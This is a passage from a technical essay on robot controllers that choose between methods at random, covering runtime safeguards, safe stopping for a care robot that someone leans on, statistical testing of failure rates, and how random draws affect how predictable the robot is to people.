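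A mixture can avoid some of these interventions. If one method's proposal fails the test, the robot can try the other methods' proposals before using the backup. In the obstacle example, at least one of the two proposals always passes. The guarantee still holds because the robot carries out only actions that have passed. But each method's share of the actions changes, so failure probabilities calculated from the original weights no longer apply.

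*Turning Safety into Competence* suggests training the policy with the safeguard in place, so that the policy learns to avoid commands the safeguard would override. In a mixture, the planner and the fuzzy controller would also have to run during this training. Otherwise the policy may never encounter the states they lead to.

### Stopping while someone leans on the robot

The backup in a Simplex system often just stops the robot. That makes sense for a robot carrying a cup, but the care robot is also meant to help people move around, and a sudden stop could make someone fall.

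Suppose a person is walking at 0.5 m/s with a hand on the robot when it stops. For a rough estimate, treat the person as a rigid pole that pivots at the toes, with a centre of mass 1 m above the floor. If the person doesn't take a step and the robot doesn't hold them back, they tip forward unless their centre of mass is at least

v / √(g/h) = 0.5 / √(9.81/1) ≈ 0.16 m

behind their toes. Most people would take a step. Someone who needs a robot's help to walk may not manage it in time, and someone leaning forward onto the robot has even less margin.

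If the robot slows down evenly over two seconds, the person only has to keep their centre of mass about 2.5 cm behind their toes to slow down with it. But this gentle stop takes 0.5 m, while hard braking at 2.5 m/s² takes 5 cm. Which states are recoverable therefore depends on whether someone is leaning on the robot, so the monitor needs a sensor to detect this, such as a force sensor in the handle. If only 0.3 m of the floor ahead is known to be clear, the robot's speed must not exceed √(2 × 0.25 × 0.3) ≈ 0.39 m/s while someone leans on it.

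Jäger and colleagues switch between several backups, which would suit this case. The robot could use the gentle stop when the handle carries weight and the hard stop otherwise. If the sensor fails, the robot should assume someone is leaning on the handle and keep the longer distance.

Even so, a child might run into the robot's path 0.2 m ahead. A hard stop could make the person fall, but if the robot stopped gently, it would hit the child. The robot can only choose the lesser harm, and its designers have to decide in advance how to compare the two harms.

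Standing still may not be safe for long either. The check by Mehmood and colleagues requires a final command that the machine can repeat forever, but a person who needs support to stand can't stay standing indefinitely. A safe plan would have to end with the person seated or held by a carer. Each rejected proposal could also jolt the person again on the way there. It therefore seems best to suspend the draw while someone is leaning on the robot and let a single method, verified for this task, walk them to a chair.

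## Testing a controller that chooses by chance

Proofs and runtime safeguards rely on a model of the robot, its sensors and its surroundings. Testing runs the controller itself, in a simulator or on the robot, and can show that the model is wrong. But when the controller chooses between methods by chance, two runs from the same start can differ, and a method with a small weight may rarely be used in the tests.

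### What a run of successes shows

If a controller fails in a fraction p of all trials, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability has dropped to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact formula for small medical studies in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The approximation is called the rule of three, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require it when a side effect has not appeared in trials.

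Few robot tests include enough runs to put a low upper limit on the failure rate. The shielded robot that moved a carrot without contact in all 20 runs may still fail up to 14% of the time. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) puts the limit for the same result at 16.8% because it uses a two-sided interval.

In the simulation by Kungurtsev and colleagues, all 1,000 episodes succeeded, which bounds the failure rate at about 0.3%. This bound applies to a simulated robot whose planner made all the task-level decisions, so it isn't evidence about the mixture. It also assumes independent episodes, and these were not quite independent because the robot carried its estimate of the patient's preferences from one episode to the next within each run of 40. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, has a similar problem because each job starts from whatever state the previous job left.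 It recommends either treating the whole run as the unit of analysis or correcting for the dependence.

If we count runs instead of episodes, 25 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 11.3% on the share of runs with any failure. If episodes are independent, this matches the earlier bound, since a failure rate of 0.3% per episode gives an 11.3% chance of at least one failure in 40 episodes. But if failures cluster, a bad run could contain dozens of them, and the failure rate per episode could be as high as 11%.

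*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that as a failure-free record grows, doubts about whether the tests are independent eventually undermine the confidence gained from it. A few isolated failures followed by many successes can help, because they make correlation between the tests less likely, so confidence can keep growing.

For rare harm, the bound requires an impractical number of tests. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers cause at most one fatal accident per 250 million km. Showing that an automated car does no worse would take about 750 million km of driving without a fatality. If a care robot may harm someone in at most one delivery in a million, it must complete three million deliveries without harming anyone, which takes 82 years at 100 deliveries a day.

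### Test results belong to their weights

Testing a whole mixture mostly tests the methods with large weights. Suppose the learned policy has a weight of 0.05 and a tester observes 1,000 independent decisions, none of them harmful. The 95% upper confidence bound on the mixture's rate of harmful decisions is then 0.3% at these weights. But the learned policy made only about 50 of those decisions, so the bound on its own rate is about 5.8%.

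If a designer later raises its weight to 0.5, the bound of 0.3% no longer holds. In the worst case, all the harm that the tests could have missed comes from the learned policy, which now decides ten times as often. The bound for the whole mixture is then about 3% per decision. More generally, if method i fails at rate fᵢ and its weight changes from wᵢ to w′ᵢ, then

Σᵢ w′ᵢfᵢ ≤ maxᵢ(w′ᵢ/wᵢ) · Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ

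so the failure rate grows at most by the largest factor by which any weight has grown. This assumes that the methods still act in the same states as before, although new weights can also take the robot to new states.

It also assumes that a single decision causes the harm. Suppose instead that an accident happens exactly when the learned policy makes at least four out of ten decisions. At a weight of 0.05, 0.1% of runs end in an accident, so there is a better than one in three chance that 1,000 test runs all succeed. At a weight of 0.5, 83% of runs end in an accident. A controller can therefore pass every test at the old weight and still fail most of the time at the new one.

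### Re-weighting old logs

A robot that records which method it drew at every decision can reuse some of its old logs after a change of weights. Each logged run receives a factor for how much more or less likely its draws are under the new weights:

r = product over all steps t of w′(iₜ) / w(iₜ)

Here iₜ is the method drawn at step t, and Y is 1 if the run failed and 0 otherwise. The average of rY over the logs is an unbiased estimate of the new failure rate if every method with a positive new weight also had a positive old one. The estimate needs no correction for the surroundings, because they respond to an action in the same way whatever the weights are.

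The estimate is unreliable if a few runs have enormous factors. The usual measure of this is the *second moment*, the average of r² under the old weights. With fixed weights, it equals Σᵢ w′ᵢ²/wᵢ for one decision and that sum to the power T for T decisions. The number of logged runs divided by the second moment is roughly the number of fresh runs that would give an equally reliable estimate.

Suppose the learned policy's weight changes from 0.05 to 0.06 and the other weights shrink in proportion. Over ten decisions, the second moment is

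(0.06²/0.05 + 0.94²/0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 1.02

and 1,000 logged runs are worth about 980 fresh ones. If the weight changes to 0.5 instead, the second moment is

(0.5²/0.05 + 0.5²/0.95)¹⁰ ≈ 16 million

and the same logs are worth less than a thousandth of one run. Small changes also add up over long runs. With 1,000 decisions per run, even the change from 0.05 to 0.06 has a second moment of about 8.

Logs recorded at a weight of 0.05 are useless for evaluating a weight of 0.5, because they contain almost no runs like most of those the new controller would produce. At 0.5, the learned policy makes at least half of the ten decisions in 62% of runs. At 0.05, it does so in about one run in 16,000. If the logs contained a run in which the learned policy made five decisions, reweighting would count that run as about 4,000 runs, while a run in which it made none would count as 0.0016.

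When the logs contain no failures, the re-weighted estimate is zero for any new weights, whether the logs provide as much evidence as 980 runs or none at all. A lack of evidence is therefore easy to overlook, so one should calculate the second moment before relying on the estimate.

### Testing the rare draws on purpose

In a simulator, a tester can run the mixture, save a copy of the state at every decision and let each method act from that copy, whether or not the draw selected it. A thousand decisions then provide 1,000 tests of the learned policy instead of 50, and if it passes them all, the bound on its failure rate drops from 5.8% to 0.3%. The states should come from runs of the mixture, since the learned policy might never reach them on its own. A tester can't restore a physical robot to an earlier state, but the robot can compute each method's proposed action and compare it with rules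 such as "no delivery before the check".

Testing each method separately can give a bound on the controller's failure rate that doesn't depend on the weights. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) explains how to size separate tests for the parts of a safety calculation and divide the permitted error between them. With three methods, each bound needs 98.3% confidence for all three to hold together with 95% confidence. If each method passes a thousand tests without a failure, the bound on each failure rate is 0.41%. We can then be 95% confident that, in the tested states, any weighting of the methods fails in at most 0.41% of decisions.

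To find harm that builds up over several decisions, the tester must test whole sequences. The tester replaces the random draw with a fixed list of methods for the robot to follow. Three methods over ten decisions give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lists, which take about 16 hours at one second per simulated run. If the surroundings are also random, each list needs several runs. In the obstacle example, where two methods steer the robot to opposite sides, 912 of the 1,024 lists end in a collision.

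Forcing is especially useful for sequences that are rare but dangerous. With the two controllers that are stable alone but not when alternated, twelve strictly alternating draws starting from the state (1, 1) raise one coordinate above 11. At equal weights, such a sequence occurs only about once in 2,048 runs.

If the planner has most of the weight, it makes sense to test first the lists in which it makes nearly all the decisions. For runs of ten decisions, the other two methods together make at most two decisions in 201 lists. At a planner weight of 0.9, these lists account for 93% of all runs. Including lists with three decisions by the other methods raises the total to 1,161 and the coverage to 98.7%. If the robot passes all 1,161 and its surroundings are not random, its failure rate is at most 1.3%, even if every untested list ends in an accident.

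For a task with 40 decisions, the number of lists has twenty digits. The tester can then group runs by how many decisions the learned policy makes. In a task with ten decisions, let fₖ be the failure rate of runs in which it makes k decisions at random positions. If its weight is w, the overall failure rate is

F(w) = Σₖ C(10, k) wᵏ (1 − w)^(10−k) fₖ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of ten. The weight appears only in factors that are known exactly, so the same tests serve for every w. If 537 runs in each of the eleven groups all succeed, which makes 5,907 runs in total, F(w) is at most 1% for every fixed w, with 95% confidence. The planner and the fuzzy controller must keep their weights relative to each other. The result also doesn't cover weights that depend on the state, because the learned policy's decisions would then no longer fall at random positions.

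### Deciding when to stop

*Statistical model checking* runs random simulations, checks each one against a formal rule and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Unlike a model checker that works through every state, it doesn't slow down just because the model has more states. However, it can sample the controller's choice of method only if each method's probability is specified, so its results hold only for those probabilities.

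Stopping a test early can easily make its result invalid. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 clean runs. Suppose a tester restarts the count after every failure and stops after 299 clean runs in a row. A controller that fails in exactly 1% of runs will pass this test after about 1,900 runs on average, and much worse controllers will pass eventually. *Physical AI* warns that bounds for a fixed number of trials don't apply if the tester can stop at any time.

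Sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let the tester check the result after every run. For the 1% limit, the tester can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.998/0.99 after every success and by 0.002/0.01 after every failure, and end the test when the score reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the expected score never rises, so the score is a supermartingale. The same inequality that limits how far the certificates for random systems can grow then shows that the score has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. Without failures the test ends after 373 runs, and each failure makes it about 200 runs longer.

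The same principle can show which of two policies is better. In *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), the score is multiplied after each pair of trials by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₀ and r₁ are the results of the old and the new policy on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers choose ξ, also between 0 and 1, from the results of earlier pairs. They evaluated the method on existing data from more than 4,500 trials on physical robots and 2,000 in simulation. The table shows how many trials it took to compare two policies on ten manipulation tasks:

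| Setting | Fixed number of trials | Sequential, success or failure | Sequential, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 5 tasks | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Physical robots, 5 tasks | 500 | 376 | 286 |

The column for success or failure uses an older sequential test, which was the most efficient of the tests compared for such results. Partial credit reduces the number of trials needed because it distinguishes a robot that completes most of a task from one that never moves. It is less suitable for testing safety, since a robot that completes seven of eight steps correctly and then delivers the wrong medicine would score well.

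The guarantee requires independent trials under unchanged conditions, so the mixture weights have to stay fixed during the test.

Even with early stopping, small differences take many trials to detect. Snyder and colleagues report that tests on physical robots usually consist of 10 to 60 trials. With 10 trials and a success rate near 50%, the uncertainty is about ±30 percentage points, according to *RoboLab* (2026), and 100 trials reduce it to about ±10. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), one policy leads another by 18 points after 20 trials each, but the chance that it is the worse policy is still more than one in ten. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 trials per policy, according to a calculation in *Physical AI*. A designer comparing weights of 0.10 and 0.15 will probably be looking for a difference of less than 10 percentage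 points.

### Searching for failures

In random testing, most of the time goes to runs without a failure. *Adaptive stress testing* instead trains a program to cause failures. The program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as sensor errors, and is rewarded for causing a failure with disturbances that are as likely as possible. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method's best-known early use, a search for the most likely ways a prototype collision avoidance system would let two aircraft collide.

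With a mixture, the search program can control the draws as well. Among all runs that end in failure, it then looks for the one with the largest value of

Σₜ [log p(xₜ) + log w(iₜ)]

where xₜ is the disturbance at step t, p its probability density and iₜ the chosen method. Suppose the learned policy has a weight of 0.05 and the planner has the rest. Choosing the learned policy once then lowers the sum by as much as a normally distributed sensor error of 2.4 standard deviations does. A joint search can find that a moderate sensor error is harmless when the planner acts on it but causes an accident when the learned policy does. Forced draws with perfect sensors would miss this, and so would a search over sensor errors in which only the planner acts.

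In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested ways to search for failures in a commercial truck planner. In their simulation, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort its perceived position. They compared random testing with two search methods, adaptive stress testing and a method that trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far. Both search methods first had 1,000 training episodes.

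| Method | Test episodes | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0 |
| Generative model | 300 | 9 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | about 284 |

The 2,000 episodes without a failure show only that the planner fails in less than 0.15% of cases under the assumed errors, by the rule of three. The search shows that the planner can fail, and how. Adaptive stress testing caused far more collisions than the generative model, but they tended to follow a single pattern. The generative model's collisions were more varied and came from errors that were much more likely to occur. In four of its nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner. These collision counts don't measure the failure rate on the road, because the search chose the errors.

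The number of failures can be a poor measure of a search. In *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026), random testing and a systematic traversal of the possible tests had similar failure rates on one robot arm but substantially different coverage. On another robot, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most promising tests, concentrated on situations near the motor limits, where the software had a known defect. This revealed a difference between two versions of the controller that was hard to see in the random results.

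A dangerous scenario needs more than one run if the controller behaves randomly. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) tested two learned driving planners four times per scenario and a deterministic planner once. The learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often in the generated scenarios than in the originals. Four runs may be too few for a mixed controller. If its random choices cause an accident in 10% of runs of a scenario, there is a 66% chance that four runs will include no accident.

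A search finds examples of failures but doesn't measure how often they happen. *Subset simulation* estimates how often a rare failure happens by dividing it into stages, such as coming within 1 m of a person, then within 0.5 m, then touching them. It estimates the probability of each stage from runs that have reached the previous one. If one run in ten reaches each stage from the one before, a failure with six stages has a probability of one in a million, but each stage is common enough to observe. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test automated driving, reports that practitioners already use similar techniques but struggle when scenarios have many parameters. A mixture makes this harder because each random draw adds another parameter.

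Testers also have to confirm simulated failures on the robot. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine many tests on a stand-in that is easier to test, such as a simulator, with a few tests on the target system. Their program learns how the two kinds of results relate in similar scenarios and uses this to correct the simulator's predictions. It then selects new scenarios that look risky but differ from those already tested. In driving, object handling and four-legged walking, it found up to twice as many failures as competing methods with the same number of tests on the target system.

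### Replaying a failure

When a mixture fails in a test, running it again will usually produce different draws, so the failure may not recur. The draws normally come from a pseudorandom number generator, whose whole output follows from one starting number, the *seed*. A tester who has recorded the seed can repeat the draws exactly.

The random draws that choose the method should have their own generator. If the learned policy also uses that generator, for example to explore, one extra request for a random number changes every later draw. Recording the chosen method at each step is safer still, and re-weighting requires that record anyway.

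On a physical robot, the same random draws don't guarantee the same run, because people and objects will be in different places. The log therefore also needs to include the sensor readings and, if the robot keeps learning, its models at the time of the run. The care robot of Kungurtsev and colleagues keeps learning, so it may choose a different route a day later even with the same seed.

The designer can also replay an accident in a simulator to find the draw that caused it. With three methods and ten decisions, there are 20 ways to change a single draw. If just one of these changes prevents the accident, the designer knows which method to examine and in which state. If none does, either several draws contributed, as when the robot in the obstacle example drives straight at the obstacle, or the cause is something all the methods share, such as a faulty position estimate.

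### Failures that proofs miss

No number of successful tests can show that a failure is impossible. Manganaris and colleagues make this point about *falsification*, the search for an input that violates a specification. Falsification is good at finding bugs, but it gives no guarantee when it finds none. A search may miss the inputs that cause failures, and random tests only put a bound on the failure rate under the conditions the tester chose. A shared safe set rules out harm in every state of the model, including states that no test would reach.

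But tests can find errors in the model itself. The care robot might stop 3 m short of the bed while its symbolic record places it at the bedside. The delivery would then count as successful in a proof based on that record, but a tester who measures where the medicine ends up would notice the error. Tests can also find failures caused by sensor faults. A proof that assumes exact positions doesn't cover the collisions that Warner and colleagues found, because those collisions depend on errors in the perceived position.

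A simulator is also a model, so simulated tests can share the mistakes of a proof. In *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a robot policy succeeded in 97.65% of trials in one simulator and in none of 68 scenarios in another. This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single author writing about their own company's testing tool. Kim attributes the gap to the change of simulator, but the tasks seem to have differed as well. Parashar and colleagues likewise warn that scenarios that look safe in a model can cause severe failures in the real system.

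If a proof assumes that the robot deviates from its predicted position by at most 2 cm per step, tests on the physical robot can check this at every step, whichever method is acting and even when no accident occurs. If 1,000 independent steps all stay within the limit, the tester can be 95% confident that the robot exceeds it in at most about 0.3% of steps. This figure applies only to the weights used in the test, because different weights may favor a method that brakes or turns more sharply, which may cause larger deviations.

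## How the weights affect what people can expect

People who live with a robot plan around it, stepping aside when they expect it to go by and holding out a hand when they expect it to give them a cup. *Predictability* is how well a person who knows the robot's task can foresee what it will do next. A mixture can reduce predictability because any draw may lead to an action the person didn't expect, even if that action is safe.

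### Predictability and related qualities

*Legibility* is how quickly an observer can infer a robot's goal from its motion. *Predictability* is how closely the motion matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) argues that the two often conflict, although earlier work often treated legibility as a result of predictable motion.

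Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. A path with cost C has a predictability score of e^(−C). For legibility, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, use a formula for the probability that the observer gives to each goal G. Let V_G(x) be the lowest cost of getting from point x to G. If the robot started at S and has reached Q, and all goals seemed equally likely at first, then

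P(G | path so far) ∝ exp[V_G(S) − V_G(Q)]

Suppose a robot crosses a room to one of two chairs, both 3 m ahead, one 0.5 m to the left and the other 0.5 m to the right. Path length has a weight of 10 per metre. If the robot heads straight for the left chair, the observer gives that chair a probability of 69% after the first metre. If it first swings left, so that it is already 0.5 m to the side after about a metre, the probability is 91%. The detour adds 9 cm to the path but cuts the predictability score by more than half. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) scores the legibility of a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal over the motion, with more weight on the early part.

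This calculation assumes that the robot keeps its goal. If the robot randomly chooses a method at every step, an observer can identify its current goal correctly and still be wrong about where it ends up, because the next method may send it toward the other chair.

*Consistency* means doing the same thing in situations that look the same. A consistent robot can still surprise someone who has never seen it work. *Explainability* means that someone can give the reasons for an action, usually afterwards. If the robot sets the table before it brings the pills, "the draw picked the learned policy" is a true explanation, but it wouldn't have helped anyone foresee the action. It also doesn't explain why the policy put the table first. In *A dichotomic approach to adaptive interaction for socially assistive robots*, De Benedictis, Umbrico and colleagues (2022) point out that reinforcement learning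 lacks the explicit structures needed to explain a robot's behavior to people.

### Fixed rules that surprise and draws that don't

Let p(a) be the probability of action a given everything the person can see, and q(a) the probability the person gives it. The person's average surprise, in bits, is

−Σ p(a) log₂ q(a) = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

The *entropy* H(p) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) is the surprise that remains for someone who knows the exact probabilities. D is the extra surprise from wrong expectations, and it is never negative.

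A deterministic robot can do badly on either term. Suppose it chooses between two routes by whether the milliseconds on its internal clock are odd or even. Nobody can see the clock, so H is 1 bit even for someone who knows the rule. Another robot might always go through the bedroom to collect the post. Its entropy is zero, but the surprise is 3.3 bits for a visitor who thinks this route has a 10% chance.

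A robot can move consistently and still be hard to predict, even after people have watched it repeatedly. Dragan and Srinivasa's *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014) tested this online with HERB, a two-armed robot that reaches for a bottle. Participants chose which of three videos showed the motion they expected. With a fairly natural motion, 25 people chose correctly 62% of the time at first and 77% after 13 demonstrations. For another 24 people, the robot followed an equally fixed rule that spared its wrist and moved its shoulder more than a person would. They improved from 34%, about the level of guessing, to 48%. When the natural motion was among the options, more of them still chose it (48%) than the motion they had just studied (43%). Among further participants, those who saw 21 demonstrations did no better, and those who saw 29 did worse.

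A controller that selects its method at random can still be completely predictable to people. If the planner, the learned policy and the fuzzy controller all propose bringing the water now, the robot will bring the water whichever method is selected. The weights affect what people can expect only when the methods would visibly do different things.

### Measuring the draw and the visible action

The entropy of the visible action is a better measure of how predictable the robot is to a person than the entropy of the method drawn, which follows directly from the weights. The entropy of the visible action can also be far lower. The table assumes that each method always makes the same proposal in a given state, and that all three methods propose visibly different actions at two of ten decisions and agree at the other eight.

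| Weights | Entropy of the method | Average entropy of the visible action | Runs that look like the main method's |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 1.58 bits | 0.32 bits | 11% |
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.92 bits | 0.18 bits | 64% |
| 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.16 bits | 0.03 bits | 96% |

When the weights are equal, no method is the main one, so the 11% is the share of runs that follow a given method throughout.

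The visible action can also have more entropy than the draw. A method that picks one of eight actions with equal probability produces 3 bits of entropy, even when its weight is 1 and the draw has none.

People who rely on a routine may find the chance that it runs unbroken easier to interpret than entropy. Suppose the usual method has a weight of 0.9 and the routine has ten decisions. If the methods differ at every decision, the routine runs unbroken 35% of the time when the controller draws a method at each step, and 90% of the time when it draws once per task. If they differ at only two decisions, the per-step figure rises to 81%. With ten differing decisions and per-step draws, the usual method would need a weight of about 0.99 to reach 90%.

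Drawing once per task also ends the uncertainty sooner than drawing at every decision. If a task has ten decisions and the two methods, weighted 0.9 and 0.1, differ at every one, ten draws contain 4.7 bits of uncertainty in total and a single draw contains 0.47. With a single draw, someone who knows both methods can tell from the first action which one the robot is following and can then predict the other nine.

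Entropy has a serious weakness as a measure of how people fare with a robot, because it ignores what the robot does to surprise them. A robot that occasionally plays a different song can have the same entropy as one that occasionally grabs someone's arm. Low entropy can even make a rare action harder to cope with, since people may have stopped watching for it. At a weight of 0.01, an action that only the minor method would choose has a surprise of 6.6 bits.

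### Training a robot to be predictable

Designers can include predictability in a robot's training. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, call their method Predictability-Aware Reinforcement Learning. It looks for a policy that maximises

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …] − k·h

The first part is the usual expected reward, discounted by γ per step. The *entropy rate* h is the long-run average uncertainty about the next state, given the current one. The weight k sets how much reward the robot should give up to reduce h.

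In state x, the uncertainty about the next state y is

l(x) = −Σ_y P(y | x) log P(y | x)

This quantity depends on the policy, so it is awkward to use as a reward in training. Jarne Ornia and colleagues therefore replace it with s(x, u), the entropy of the next state after an action u. On average, s is never larger than l, and the two are equal if the policy doesn't choose actions at random. The researchers prove that some such policy achieves the lowest possible entropy rate, so a robot never needs to act randomly to be as predictable as possible in this sense.

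The replacement needs care in a mixture because s leaves out the uncertainty from drawing a method at random. If every action has a certain outcome, s is zero everywhere, and a designer using it to tune the weights would see no difference between equal weights and a single method. The true entropy rate could still be as high as 1.58 bits per decision.

With the true entropy, the objective discourages mixing, at least for a single decision. Suppose the planner's action is worth 10, the policy's action is worth 11, and each bit of entropy subtracts 1. Equal weights give 10.5 − 1 = 9.5, which is worse than using either method alone. The expected reward is linear in the weights and −H is convex, so their sum is always largest when one method has all the weight.

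The experiments compare this training with a standard algorithm, PPO, on simulated robots. The table shows two of them, a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged "half-cheetah", when the trained policies acted without randomness:

| k | Ant, reward | Ant, entropy rate | Half-cheetah, reward | Half-cheetah, entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,014 | 0.52 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 2,634 | −0.41 | 5,342 | 0.11 |
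| 0.25 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

The entropy rates can be negative because the states are continuous. The researchers estimate them as the average logarithm of a squared prediction error, so the ant's change from 0.52 to −6.44 means that the typical error became about thirty times smaller. In exchange, the ant lost 60% of its reward. The half-cheetah became more predictable with little or no loss of reward up to k = 0.25. Its apparent gains in reward may be due to chance, because the rewards have standard deviations of 1,000 points or more.

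The most predictable ants stayed within a tiny range of positions and angles. A robot that stands still is easy to predict, and a large k pushes training toward standing still. In a driving simulation, cars trained with k = 1 drove about 10% more slowly than those trained with PPO and stopped overtaking. Their total reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9 because their runs lasted longer.

In two other simulated tasks, the robots also learned to avoid unpredictable surroundings. One gave up 5% of its reward to switch off a moving obstacle before it crossed the room, and the other took a path around a slippery floor.

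The same data show that randomness can reduce reward during use. The standard walking policies, which normally sample their actions from a bell curve, earned 23% to 28% more reward on three simulated robots when they always took the mean action. This randomness is within a single policy, so the result is only weak evidence about choosing at random between a planner and a fuzzy controller. It does suggest that randomness that helps in training is worth switching off afterwards.

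No people took part in these experiments. A trained model made the predictions, and HERB's odd but consistent motion shows that people may fail to foresee what such a model could easily predict. Jarne Ornia and colleagues don't claim that a low entropy rate is always desirable. They also leave open how to extend the method to cases where the state is only partly visible, as it normally is for a person watching a robot.

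### What studies with people found

In the most relevant study, by Dragan and colleagues, 18 people prepared tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with legible, predictable and erratic motion. The erratic motion came from a planner that finds collision-free paths by random sampling. The researchers generated several erratic paths in advance and kept the least legible, so everyone saw the same one. Because the robot made no random draws during the task, the study didn't test a mixture.

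The type of motion had a large effect on how long people took to identify the cup (R² = 0.67). They took a third less time with legible motion than with predictable motion, and by far the longest with erratic motion. They also rated the erratic motion lower for trust, comfort and teamwork, although the robot always reached the right cup. Some thought it was choosing at random, and one said it had "tricked me". Another was less confident even when she already knew which cup it would take. These reactions matter for mixtures because people may see intention, even deception, in what is only chance. But the sample was small, and choosing the least legible path probably made the effect larger.

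Participants also rated the legible motion as at least as predictable as the motion designed to be predictable. But in an online follow-up with 16 people who didn't have to guess a goal, about 70% said the predictable motion was closer to what they expected. A questionnaire about predictability may therefore partly measure how easy the robot is to work with.

Dragan and Srinivasa found much smaller effects in an online study with 432 participants. People watched a dot, HERB or a human hand reach for one of two objects. They rated the predictable path 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the legible one on a seven-point scale, but the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.02). For HERB, the predictable path had no advantage. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One expected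 it to grasp from above, and another thought it would push against the second object for support. A designer can't choose weights that match everyone's expectations if they differ this much.

In another experiment, with 297 people, moderate exaggeration made the robot's goal easier to recognise, but more exaggeration brought no further benefit. In a follow-up with 90 people, strong exaggeration lowered their confidence, and more of them believed the robot was heading for neither object.

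Newer work mostly builds on these results. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites studies in which legible motion improved people's trust, comfort and sense of safety. These benefits come from a robot clearly showing a goal it already has, so they may disappear if the next draw changes the goal.

Predictability can also make people careless. In the familiarization study, 16 people stood as close to HERB as they felt was safe. Even before they had seen it move, they stood about 84 cm from the arm, which could reach 114 cm. After the demonstrations they moved 19 cm closer, and half of them then stood too close. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion may sometimes be safer because it prevents over-trust. The evidence is weak, since the increase in over-trust was only marginally significant. Telling people the safe distance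 would also be a better remedy than making the motion less predictable.

Research with the people a care robot would serve addresses this question less directly. In *Introducing CARESSER*, Andriella, Torras and colleagues (2022) studied 22 older adults with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment, who solved cognitive exercises with a therapist and later with a robot that learned how much help to give. The robot kept their performance stable, more so than the therapist did, and its help eventually matched what the therapist preferred. This shows that a learned policy can work with this group. But the robot used a single policy, not a mixture, and the research questions covered performance, engagement and the therapist's preferences, not whether patients could predict the robot's actions.

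### Errors that people can't learn to expect

Random draws also make it harder for people to catch mistakes. Suppose a robot makes 20 deliveries a day and brings the wrong item in one of them. If the mistake is always in one of the two deliveries made after dark, a carer can learn the pattern and check only those two. If it happens whenever a random draw picks a particular method, every delivery looks equally risky, and the carer has to check all 20.

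Both cases have the same overall error rate, so a test that measures only this rate would not distinguish them. A designer could instead work out how many deliveries a carer must check to catch 90% of the errors. In this example, the carer must check at most two a day for the regular errors and 18 for the random ones.

The robot could reduce the difference by showing which method chose the item. A carer could then check only the items that the unreliable method chose. But if the robot can identify the risky deliveries, it could also check them itself or leave the choice to a more reliable method.

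### The case for some randomness

A robot that always does what it currently considers best may never discover something better. A robot that makes 100 decisions a day, each with a 5% chance of being random, tries about five random actions daily, and some may turn out to suit the person. A robot may also be unpredictable on purpose. Jarne Ornia and colleagues mention research on maximising entropy to make patrol robots' movements hard to predict.

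People may also get bored with a robot that tells the same joke every morning. Choosing among eight songs at random produces 3 bits of entropy, but someone who expects "music after lunch" still gets it, and they probably didn't plan around which song would play.

These benefits don't require the robot to draw methods at random for every decision. It can choose a song at random and still deliver medicine by a fixed procedure. It can also adapt to the person without relying on chance. Andriella and colleagues give their robot an initial policy based on the therapist's knowledge and earlier sessions, partly to avoid early exploration that could lead it into undesirable states. The robot can also ask before making a larger change, such as moving the evening walk to a new time.

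Whether a choice is harmless depends on the person. One resident may welcome a different cup, while another may refuse the drink because of it. It seems safer to let the person or a carer decide which choices the robot may vary than to rely only on whether an action can cause physical harm.

### Making a mixture easier to foresee

Drawing a method once per task keeps more routines unbroken, so people see fewer unusual runs. However, each unusual run may differ more from what they know, because the robot follows another method for the whole task.

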